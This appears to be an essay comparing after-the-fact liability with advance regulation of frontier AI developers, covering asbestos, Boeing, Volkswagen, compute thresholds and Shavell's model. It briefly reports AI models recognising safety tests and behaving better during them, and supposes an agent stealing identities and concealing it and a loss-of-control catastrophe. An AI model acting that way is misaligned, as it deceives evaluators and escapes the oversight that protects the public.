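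Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected. A trust for its victims began paying in 1988 and soon ran short of money. In 1995 the trust started paying 10 per cent of each claim's assessed value, and it later cut that to about 5 per cent. At that rate, a worker with a claim worth $100,000 would receive about $5,000 from the trust, though many workers could also claim against other companies.

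Such a delay weakens deterrence even for a company that is certain to pay. If the harm in the running example took 30 years to appear, the $8m saving would be worth only $1.9m today at 5 per cent interest, too little to justify the $6m precaution. Adding interest would raise the award to $432m, which fewer companies could pay.

Limited liability made things worse for some victims. Cape Industries, a British company, mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in the United States through a subsidiary. Americans who had fallen ill won a judgment in Texas, where Cape had not defended the case, and tried to collect in England. In *Adams v Cape* (1990), the English Court of Appeal refused to treat the subsidiary's presence in America as Cape's own, so the victims could not enforce the judgment there.

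Advance rules might not have prevented the disaster. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories from the early 1930s, and workers kept falling ill for decades. But asbestos shows how a harm can fail the test on timing and then, as claims pile up, on ability to pay. It was also hard to trace an illness to one company, since many workers had handled several companies' products.

### Applying the test to a frontier developer

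The harms a frontier developer could cause range from a single bad answer to a global catastrophe, so the test gives different results for different harms. The entries below are rough judgements and assume the developer is currently valuable and has not hidden its assets in a subsidiary.

| Harm | Can the developer pay? | Can victims trace it? | Will anyone sue in time? | Will courts function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
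| Copying authors' books to train a model | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous medical advice to a user | Yes | Usually, from chat records | Often | Yes |
| Small losses to each of a million people | Yes | Rarely | Only if they can sue as a group | Yes |
| A cyberattack that does $100bn of damage | Perhaps | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| A cyberattack that does $5tn of damage | No | Uncertain | Yes | Probably |
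| Loss of control that kills everybody | No | No | No | No |

A cyberattack may be hard to trace to a particular AI model because criminals do not disclose which model they used, and may have used several. Even when victims know which model was involved, they may not know who is liable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives inaccurate advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Distance can discourage even victims who know whom to sue. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead.

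The policy writer Dean Ball opposes almost all AI regulation, but in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (Hyperdimensional, May 2026) he makes an exception for catastrophic risks, partly because the damage can far exceed what any company could pay. Ball imagines that somebody uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5tn of damage. Anthropic was then worth $800bn, less than a sixth of that, so a lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt it. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, Ball argues, the company has little incentive to pay real costs today to avoid it.

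AI companies' valuations can change quickly, but even a company worth $2tn, two and a half times as much, could cover at most 40 per cent of Ball's $5tn. For scale, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina and Covid. Katrina did an estimated $125bn of damage, which a $2tn company might be able to pay. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16tn, eight times what such a company is worth.

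The comparison also overstates what the company could pay, because a market valuation is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, and in AI most of those profits are a long way off. *After the AI Crash* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took in $13bn and $4bn of revenue in 2025, while analysts at J.P. Morgan expected the industry to need $650bn a year to justify its planned investment. Revenue has grown quickly since then, but the valuations still depend on further growth.

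A disaster could end that growth. Customers would leave, the government might order the model offline, and investors would sell their shares before any trial began. The company could not raise money by issuing new shares, because nobody would buy them. It would still own some cash, its computing equipment and the model that caused the disaster. If the company lost 90 per cent of a $2tn valuation, the remaining $200bn would cover 4 per cent of a $5tn loss, and lenders and suppliers would also have claims on that money.

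Tsalidis (2026) argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes because one failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. Strict liability would spare victims from proving carelessness, which could matter a great deal for a $10bn harm, but for a $5tn harm strict liability would mainly increase the part of the judgment that nobody could collect.

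### When nobody is left to sue

Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability to AI causing an extinction-level event. Ball is sceptical of that risk, and the argument about a $5tn cyberattack does not depend on it. But a company would have no chance of paying for extinction, so its expected penalty would be zero however large the damages in the statute. The *h/q* formula cannot set a penalty for this case, because it would mean dividing by zero.

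Executives would die along with everybody else, so they have a reason to be careful apart from the law, but it is weaker than it looks. Someone who fears for their own life and their family's is considering only a handful of the eight billion deaths, and might accept a small risk in return for great wealth or a place in history. They might also think that holding back would not make them any safer. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who had held back on AI and humanoid robots but came to believe that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

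Courts could also fail victims in a disaster that most people survived. Tran discusses harms that no single state could remedy, such as a war that AI-enabled weapons start or escalate. A government might also prefer not to enforce a judgment. Friedman suggests that it could be better to keep the developer responsible in business if it were uniquely placed to prevent further harm, or if its staff and technology might otherwise go to someone less scrupulous. Developers that expected such a rescue would have less reason to fear liability.

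### Rich companies have much to lose

Ball's phrase "little incentive" is probably too strong. A company would want to avoid a disaster that would destroy it, even if it did not face the whole $5tn. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, grants that frontier developers have strong incentives to avoid catastrophic failures, which would hurt their reputations and bring on stricter regulation. A collapse in the company's valuation would hurt victims' chances of compensation more than it would weaken this incentive, because shareholders lose their money whether a court takes it or customers leave.

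Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, answered Ball with numbers. If the $5tn attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500m to society. Baker assumes that an $800bn company would go bankrupt if it had to pay $400bn, so prevention is worth only $40m to the company. This probably understates the incentive, since shareholders in a bankrupt company lose the full $800bn, which would make prevention worth $80m to them. For a $2tn company the figure would be $200m, still less than half of the value to society.

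A company's safety spending may fall short by less than its share of the loss would suggest, because the first safety measures usually achieve the most. In a version of Baker's model with diminishing returns, the company bears 8 per cent of the loss but spends $13.3m on safety, which is 38 per cent of the $35.2m society would want. The exact figures mean little because Baker assumed the shape of the curve, but a company that can't pay for a catastrophe may still do a good deal to prevent one.

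Most AI harms are also small enough for a large developer to pay for. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright lawsuit, the largest such settlement in history according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), and it remained in business. A large developer would also survive nearly any claim by a single user, and many accidents that injured hundreds of people. For harms like these, doubts about whether the developer can pay are no reason to prefer advance rules, though difficulty in tracing the harm or suing over it might be. When the victims are customers, the developer faces market pressure as well as the threat of damages. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that users who suffer harm can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, whereas third parties have no such leverage. For example, a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted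 attack may never have bought anything from the developer.

The reply is weakest for a developer in financial trouble. In Akey and Appel's study, pollution rose mainly where the subsidiary was less solvent, or where its parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. An AI developer that is running out of money may have a model almost as dangerous as the market leader's and far less to lose. If investors lost confidence in the whole industry, several developers could be in that position at once.

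Even a healthy developer weighs its possible losses against its possible gains, and Friedman points out that the first company to market with a highly capable model could gain enormously. Suppose releasing a model a few months early adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that does $5tn of harm to others and wipes out the $2tn company responsible. The early release then costs shareholders an expected $20bn and everybody else an expected $50bn, but shareholders still gain on average if it raises the company's value by slightly more than 1 per cent.

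## Check whether a regulator could write and police a good rule in advance

When no later penalty can cover a harm, the alternative is a rule set in advance. The rule will help only if a regulator can work out what it should require and check whether companies obey it.

### What a regulator has to know

To require the right precaution, a regulator has to know how large the risk is, which precautions reduce it, what they cost, and how companies differ. Logue stresses how much information this takes. A regulator that orders every widget factory to fit a particular filter has to know what the filter costs and how much smoke it stops. It also has to know that no other filter, fuel or cut in production would work as well for less. A regulator that taxes the smoke needs to know only how much harm the smoke does, and can leave the rest to the factory. A court that applies strict liability can wait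 until the harm has happened and measure it, which is usually easier than predicting it.

| Who acts | Size of the risk | Which precautions work | What they cost | How companies differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that requires a named precaution | Must predict it | Must know | Must know | Must know |
| Regulator that sets a tax | Must predict it | Need not know | Need not know | Must know, or charge everybody the average |
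| Court under negligence | Must estimate it for one case | Must know for one case | Must know for one case | Need not know |
| Court under strict liability | Measures the harm done | Need not know | Need not know | Need not know |

Under liability, the company has to make the predictions instead of the regulator, so what matters is which of them knows more. A couple who run a roadside hotel probably know less about fires than the people who write the fire code, whereas a large manufacturer probably knows more about its products than any agency does. But Logue accepts that governments sometimes know more than even the largest companies. For example, an intelligence service may know which groups are trying to make a biological weapon, and an AI developer would want to know that before deciding what to test for.

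Frontier developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, though they disagree about how dangerous the models are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also planned to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. A regulator could learn a lot from these evaluators, but companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily.

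A regulator needs much less knowledge to write some rules. Logue thinks direct commands work especially well as minimum standards, where nearly every company should take the same precaution. A fire inspector doesn't need to know the ideal level of safety for each hotel to see that a large hotel with one exit is too dangerous. A duty to protect frontier models from theft might be such a standard, since it is hard to think of a frontier developer that should leave its models unguarded. A regulator would find it much harder to specify how many weeks of testing a new model needs.

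### One rule for unlike companies

Suppose a regulator requires every AI developer to test each new model for four weeks, which costs $2m. One developer sells a model that suggests recipes, and the testing prevents $100,000 of expected harm. Another sells an agent that hospitals let into their computer networks, and the testing prevents $10m of expected harm. Another four weeks of testing the agent would prevent $5m more, for another $2m. The rule makes the recipe company spend $1.9m more than the testing is worth, and it gives the agent's developer no reason to run the second four weeks.

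The regulator could write one rule for products that suggest recipes and another for products used in hospitals. But it would then have to decide which rule applies to each company, and companies would have a reason to describe their products as harmless. General-purpose models make this harder, because the same model may be used both to suggest recipes and to read medical records.

A rule can also be too strict for everybody. The European Commission's draft of the EU's AI Act required the data behind high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) object in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that this conflicts with basic ideas in statistics. A developer can tell whether data contain errors only by comparing them with the truth, which it usually doesn't have. Even perfect data become outdated as the world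 changes, and privacy or copyright law may stop a developer from collecting missing data. Kretschmer and colleagues would rely mainly on liability instead.

Legislators softened the wording before they passed the Act in 2024. The final text requires data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Companies can meet that requirement, but they are less sure what it means.

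### When a precise rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains what legislators gain and lose by being precise. For Kaplow, a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a driver's speed was excessive. What people usually call a safety standard, such as a duty to install sprinklers, is therefore a rule. Neither rules nor standards depend on harm, since the police can stop a driver for excessive speed before anybody crashes.

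A rule takes more work to write than an open-ended standard, because officials have to find the right answer for every situation in advance. But a standard takes more work to apply, because everyone it covers has to guess what a court would think and each court has to work out the answer again. Rules are therefore the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

Suppose a precise rule on testing AI models costs $10m to research and write, while an open-ended standard that requires "reasonable testing" costs $1m. Each time a company releases a model, the company and the regulator together spend $10,000 applying the rule or $100,000 applying the standard. The rule saves $90,000 per model, so it recovers the extra $9m after 100 models. If developers release 50 models a year, the rule has to stay up to date for two years to break even. If it is out of date after six months, it will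 have saved only $2.25m.

Kaplow notes that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. This is an advantage of precise rules while they are right, but it also means companies will keep following a rule that has become wrong. Courts can gradually make an open-ended standard more precise, because the first judgment guides later cases. With AI, however, the first judgment may concern a kind of model that companies no longer sell.

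This suggests that rules for a technology that changes every month should be precise about the things that change slowly. A developer's deadline for reporting an accident and its duty to keep records need not depend on how anybody builds models. Tests and safety techniques do depend on that, so a legislature should describe them in general terms or leave them to somebody who can revise the details within weeks.

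### What Galle and Logue disagree about

Galle's *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* argues against what it describes as a consensus that governments should act after harm, when they know more. Logue doubts that this consensus exists, and points out that Galle is mainly defending prices that companies pay in advance, such as taxes, rather than detailed commands. Their debate is mainly about companies' ability to pay, short-sightedness, politics and the differences between companies.

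They largely agree that a price charged in advance can reach a judgment-proof company. Logue imagines that each widget has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and doing $10m of harm, which makes the expected harm $100 per widget. A company with only $2m to lose would expect to pay just $20 per widget in liability. A tax could charge it the full $100, because the company would pay a small sum on every widget rather than $10m after an explosion. An order to spend $75 per widget on a safer design would work too. But to set the right tax, the regulator has to know the chance of harm. For an AI model that might do $5tn of harm, the right tax is $50m if the chance is 1 in 100,000 and $50bn if it is 1 in 100, and experts' estimates of the chance differ by at least that much.

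To deal with short-sighted managers, Logue suggests compulsory liability insurance, which turns a distant penalty into a regular bill. Logue also notes that regulators have biases of their own. A minister who faces an election next year might be no more far-sighted than a chief executive.

Galle argues that a government may promise to punish companies later, then back down when they lobby against the penalty. If companies expect that lobbying to work, the promise won't deter them. Logue replies that a government can set up a permanent scheme that pays victims automatically, as workers' compensation does, so lawmakers don't have to vote on each penalty. Victims and their lawyers then lobby to keep the scheme. American tort law has survived decades of lobbying, which supports Logue. But in 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, and ended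 suits already under way. Galle's worry is therefore realistic, although companies can also lobby to weaken an advance rule.

A regulator that knows only the average harm from widgets has to charge every maker the same tax, which is too high for makers of safe widgets and too low for makers of dangerous ones. Logue notes that these two errors don't cancel out. Under liability, each maker instead pays for its own accidents.

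Galle argues that the regulator can sort companies into a few groups and charge each group a different price. Galle's simulations assume that the loss from a wrong price depends on the gap between what a company pays and what it should pay, and that the government can assign each company the available price closest to what it should pay. Logue reports that three prices produced a quarter of the loss that a single price did. Galle concludes that even modest information in advance removes most of the problem, and that courts may spend too much on finding an exact figure for each defendant.

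Sorting companies into a few groups and taxing each group at its own rate can be much more accurate than a single tax, but it can be less accurate if dangerous companies pass themselves off as safe. Suppose six makers sell equal numbers of widgets, with expected harm per widget of $10, $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60. Suppose also that the loss from setting a tax too high or too low grows with the square of the error, as economists often assume. A single tax of $35 per widget gives squared errors that add up to 1,750. Taxes of $15, $35 and $55 on three pairs of makers cut the total to 150. But if the two most dangerous makers pass themselves off as the safest and pay $15, the total rises to 3,350, almost twice that of the single tax. Logue raises this objection without the numbers, and adds that insurers already sort their customers into groups of similar risk.

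Because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, a regulator could study each one separately. But it would have trouble estimating the harm each might do, as insurers do, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate from. For ordinary accidents with plenty of data, Logue's case for liability seems stronger if the company can pay, while Galle's is stronger if it can't.

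### Liability when nobody agrees about the risk

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that disagreement about AI is a reason to prefer liability. A legislature needs some agreement about how dangerous AI is before it can set sensible requirements, and a regulator that approves models has to decide which risks are acceptable. A liability law doesn't need that agreement, because what a company pays depends on the harm that actually happens.

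Suppose an optimist thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1bn of harm, and a pessimist thinks the chance is 1 in 100. The optimist's expected harm is $100,000, and the pessimist's is $10m. A $2m test that would prevent the harm is worth the money only by the pessimist's estimate, so they will never agree to require it. But they might both accept a law that makes the developer pay for any harm, because the optimist would expect it to cost the developer only $100,000 on average.

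This is a good argument about how to win a vote, but the developer still has to decide whether to run the test, and its managers will skip it if they agree with the optimist. The developers who move fastest are probably those who think the risk is small, so liability leaves the decision to people who are more likely than average to underestimate it. They would soon learn their mistake from a run of small claims, but if the harm is a catastrophe, they would learn it only after the damage was done.

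Courts would also face part of the disagreement. If criminals attack a hospital with the help of an AI model, a stolen password and a careless employee, the court has to decide whether the attack would have succeeded without the model. Experts who disagree about how much models help attackers will disagree about that too. The court then has to value the damage, which is much harder for a cancelled operation than for a repair bill. Strict liability does not remove these questions, though they are narrower than asking how dangerous AI is in general, because they concern one event that left evidence.

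Weil acknowledges that courts in negligence cases examine only some of the choices that create risk. When a large car hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Weil expects them to ask only whether AI developers used well-established safety techniques, not whether they should have built the model at all.

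Weil therefore helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases where no human is clearly at fault. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent might steal people's identities and hide what it did. Under the bill, the developer would be liable for conduct that would make a human liable, provided that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct. Victims would not have to identify the precaution that the developer missed. But legislators would have to pass the bill, and those who disagree about AI might also disagree about whether to do so.

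### A threshold that aged

Many policymakers who wanted to regulate only the most capable AI models identified them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same number to define a frontier model. This measure is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts, nobody needs to argue about what it means, and small companies can be sure that they are exempt.

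The threshold of 10²⁶ operations relied on the most capable models continuing to need that much computation. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less. Claude models were among the most capable in the world. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, points out that Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training. California's law also counts those stages, so counting them doesn't put the models over the threshold.

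According to a reply in the same discussion, "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under SB 53. But the company's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not cover a model below that threshold, even a very capable one. The law would not apply at all to a company that never crossed the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will also fall below it. If efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2028 can use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ in 2026.

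Lowering the cutoff brings the opposite problem of catching harmless models, and it can still miss dangerous ones. In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic set the cutoff at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed cutoff. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, since many of the Claude models released in 2026 were above the cutoff by less than a factor of ten. But Sacks is probably right that more small companies would cross it as computing gets cheaper.

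A different measure might take longer to become outdated. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

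Any single number is likely to go out of date, so a legislature that uses one should also decide who will revise it and when. SB 53 has California's technology department recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### How Boeing and Volkswagen got past their regulators

Even a good rule needs somebody to check that companies follow it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each new type of American airliner, but it employs too few engineers to check everything. Since 2009 it has authorised a unit of Boeing employees to approve much of the company's work on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to this unit, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

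Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about this change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. MCAS acted on false sensor readings in two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5bn to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

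The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing employees because they understood the plane best, but their employer wanted approval quickly. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. American flying became far safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, but delegation is risky when the regulator no longer has enough experts to notice what the company has left out. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would need its own specialists to repeat some of them.

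Volkswagen did its own testing too, but its deception worked because it knew exactly what the regulator's test looked like. American officials measured emissions in a laboratory while cars ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company sold nearly 500,000 of them in the United States, starting with its 2009 models, and about 11m worldwide.

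Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. They published their results in 2014, and the Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3bn in penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7bn. The penalties were heavy, but for more than five years the company had good reason to think it would never pay them. The limit was clear and strict, but regulators could have caught the breach much earlier with a few unannounced road tests. The European Union began to require road tests in 2017.

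Safety tests for AI have the same weakness. Recent models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, although no engineer programmed them to, and may behave better during the test. An AI regulator would therefore need to examine both test results and records of how people use a model after release.

### When the industry shapes the rule

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, because an industry gains a great deal from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Companies also have information that regulators need and jobs that regulators may want later. Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones, because an established company may welcome an expensive rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

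Critics accused Anthropic's draft bill of failing in both of these ways. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained the confidential draft, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1bn of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices.

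Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that later bargaining starts from such a draft, so a company that opens with weak terms makes a strong law less likely. Sacks made the opposite complaint, that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage.

Neither complaint proves that the draft was bad, and legislators who refused to hear from AI companies would probably write worse rules. It helps if legislators publish what companies send them and ask rivals, independent researchers and likely victims to criticise it. Courts are somewhat harder to capture, because a judge hears cases about many industries while an AI agency would deal with only one. But companies can still persuade a legislature to change the liability law that judges apply, as the gun makers did.

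### Signs that a rule is failing

Any of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but each is a reason to look again at the rule or at how the regulator enforces it:

- Companies pass their tests while the harm barely falls. Between 2000 and 2014 the European Union cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars by more than 80 per cent, but emissions on the road fell by only about 40 per cent.
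- Serious incidents happen outside the rule. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, calls the omission a mistake.
- Many new products sit just below a threshold. Companies may be avoiding the rule, or the technology may have moved on, and in both cases the threshold no longer separates dangerous products from safe ones.
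- Journalists, academics or competitors find most of the breaches, as happened with Volkswagen.
- Nobody ever fails an inspection. The regulator can find out whether companies really are that careful by arriving unannounced or changing the test.
- The regulator's own experts object to approvals and their managers overrule them. Congressional investigators found that this had happened at the FAA, where managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's engineers.

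## Compare the two methods on the same numbers, then combine them

A penalty after harm does too little when a company can't pay or nobody sues. An advance rule works badly when the regulator knows too little about the companies it covers. To choose between the two methods, a legislator has to judge which failure would cost more.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell compares liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each method costs to run. The first factor usually favours liability, because most people understand their own activities better than officials do. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, since courts act only after someone is hurt. The case for regulation is stronger when injurers may be unable to pay or may escape a lawsuit.

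Suppose somebody chops down a tree in their back yard. No regulator could know how likely that tree is to hit the neighbour's garage. If it does, everyone will know who is responsible, and the owner can probably afford the repair. Liability suits this case, and no country licenses the felling of every garden tree. Rules set in advance suit milk pasteurisation, because officials can easily find out which procedure is safe, and much the same procedure works for every dairy.

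The choice is harder for a frontier developer. It knows more about its models than any regulator does, which favours liability, but it could do more harm than it could pay for, which favours regulation. We can't decide a case like this from a list of factors unless we can weigh them against each other.

### The model

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) weighs the parties' better knowledge of harm against the two ways they can escape payment. In his model, many parties run the same risky activity, but an accident would do more harm in some cases than in others. Each party knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across the group.

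As before, *x* is what a party spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. The ideal level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A party reaches it when one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected harm, so parties that could do more harm should spend more.

Under liability, a party also considers its chance of escaping payment. Let *q* be the chance that victims sue and *y* the party's assets. The party can't pay more than *y*, so it minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the two. This is the same problem as before, with *q* · min(*h*, *y*) in place of *h*, so the party takes the care that would be ideal for a smaller accident. For example, a party with $60,000 in assets that could do $100,000 of harm, and has a 50% chance of being sued, takes as much care as if the harm were $30,000.

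A regulator doesn't have that problem, because everybody must meet the standard before starting the activity. But it can't tell the parties apart, so it must choose one standard, *s*, for all of them. It minimises *s + p(s) · E(h)*, where *E(h)* is the average harm. The best single standard is therefore the ideal care for an average party, which makes safer parties spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

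Shavell shows that regulation is better than liability if *q* (the chance of a lawsuit) or *y* (the party's assets) is low enough, or if the parties are similar enough that one standard suits nearly all of them. Otherwise liability is better. If victims always sue and every party can pay in full, liability alone produces the ideal level of care.

### Worked example

In Shavell's example, *p(x)* is *e*^(−0.1*x*), so each extra $10 of care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63 per cent. The harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. For a harm of *h* dollars, ideal care is 10 × ln(0.1*h*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The average harm is $55,000, so the best single standard is 10 × ln(5,500), or $86.12.

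Shavell says which method does better but does not report the average costs. The costs in the table are calculated from the formulas and include both spending on care and the remaining harm.

| Method | Care if harm would be $10,000 | Care if harm would be $100,000 | Average total cost | Excess over the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care for each party | $69.08 | $92.10 | $94.6 | – |
| Single standard | $86.12 | $86.12 | $96.1 | $1.5 |
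| Liability: $80,000 in assets, 90% chance of suit | $68.02 | $88.82 | $94.7 | $0.1 |
| Liability: $60,000 in assets, 50% chance of suit | $62.15 | $80.06 | $99.4 | $4.8 |

When parties can usually pay and victims usually sue, liability comes within about 10 cents of the ideal, while the single standard is off by $1.50. When parties have less money and often escape lawsuits, liability is off by $4.80 and the standard is clearly better.

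The results in the table also depend on how much the parties differ. If every party would do exactly $55,000 of harm, the standard would be right for all of them and reach the ideal. Liability with a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit would then cost about 6 cents more than the standard, so even this mild weakness would make it the worse method.

Shavell's model sets damages equal to the harm, but courts could multiply damages to make up for harms that don't lead to a lawsuit. With a 50 per cent chance of suit, courts would double them. Parties with $60,000 in assets would then take ideal care if they could do up to $30,000 of harm. Those that could do between $30,000 and $60,000 would take more care than before, but still too little, and those that could do $60,000 or more would take the same care as before. The average cost would fall from $99.4 to $98.1, still higher than under the standard.

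### Use a lower standard when companies are also liable

A legislature can set a standard and keep liability as well. Each party then spends what the standard requires or what liability makes worthwhile, whichever is larger. Shavell shows that using both is best when liability is somewhat weak but still strong enough to make some parties do more than the standard requires.

A standard combined with liability should usually be lower than one used alone. Without liability, the regulator has to base the standard on the average party. If liability will lead the more dangerous parties to exceed the standard anyway, the regulator can base it on the safer parties, who would fall short of it under liability alone.

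In the case with $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of suit, the best joint standard is about $70. It affects only the parties that would do $10,000, $11,000 or $12,000 of harm, and $70 is the ideal care for their average of $11,000. If the regulator kept the standard at $86.12 and added liability, more than half of the parties would have to spend more than they otherwise would, mostly for too little benefit. The average cost would rise to $95.8, about a dollar more than with liability alone.

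In the case with $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance, liability would not lead anyone to spend more than $80.06 on care. The best standard therefore stays at $86.12, and adding liability does not increase the care that parties take. Victims might still want liability for the compensation.

Joint use is the best method in the first case, but only by a small margin. Recomputing the costs shows that the $70 standard saves about a tenth of a cent per party compared with liability alone, which is far less than a single inspection would cost.

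Combining the two methods gains more when liability affects some companies more strongly than others. Suppose half the parties have $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, while the other half have $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance. On Shavell's formulas, liability alone costs $97.1 on average, the single standard costs $96.1, and a standard of about $84.6 combined with liability costs $95.9. The standard raises care among the parties that liability barely affects, while liability leads some of the others to do more than the standard requires. *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) shows that differences in wealth can justify using both methods even without enforcement errors. This case seems closer to the AI industry, where a rich developer and a nearly bankrupt one may offer models with similar abilities.

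Using both methods can cost companies less than twice as much as using one. If the threat of a lawsuit would have made a restaurant install sprinklers anyway, a rule that requires them adds little to its costs. Professor Kahn argues that studies have greatly overstated the cost of regulation by ignoring this overlap.

Writers on AI often defend one method by pointing to a weakness in the other. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites scholars who prefer advance regulation because it can prevent harms instead of just compensating for them, and because some AI harms may stay hidden for a long time. Tran argues that even sophisticated advance rules can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system, and wants more attention to what happens afterwards. Both points can be true, and together they favour using both methods. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025)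 says American tort law can fill the gap before legislators act and usefully supplement their rules afterwards.

### When the regulator knows something companies don't

So far the parties have known everything about their own risks. Shavell also considers a risk with two parts, one that only the party knows and one that only the regulator knows. For example, a chemical company might know how much of a solvent it stores, while the regulator has better evidence of how poisonous it is.

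In the example, the part the party knows ranges from $0 to $90,000. The part the regulator knows is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and parties know only that these three figures are equally likely. Each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing a lawsuit.

| Part known only to the regulator | Best standard without liability | Best standard with liability |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | $0 |
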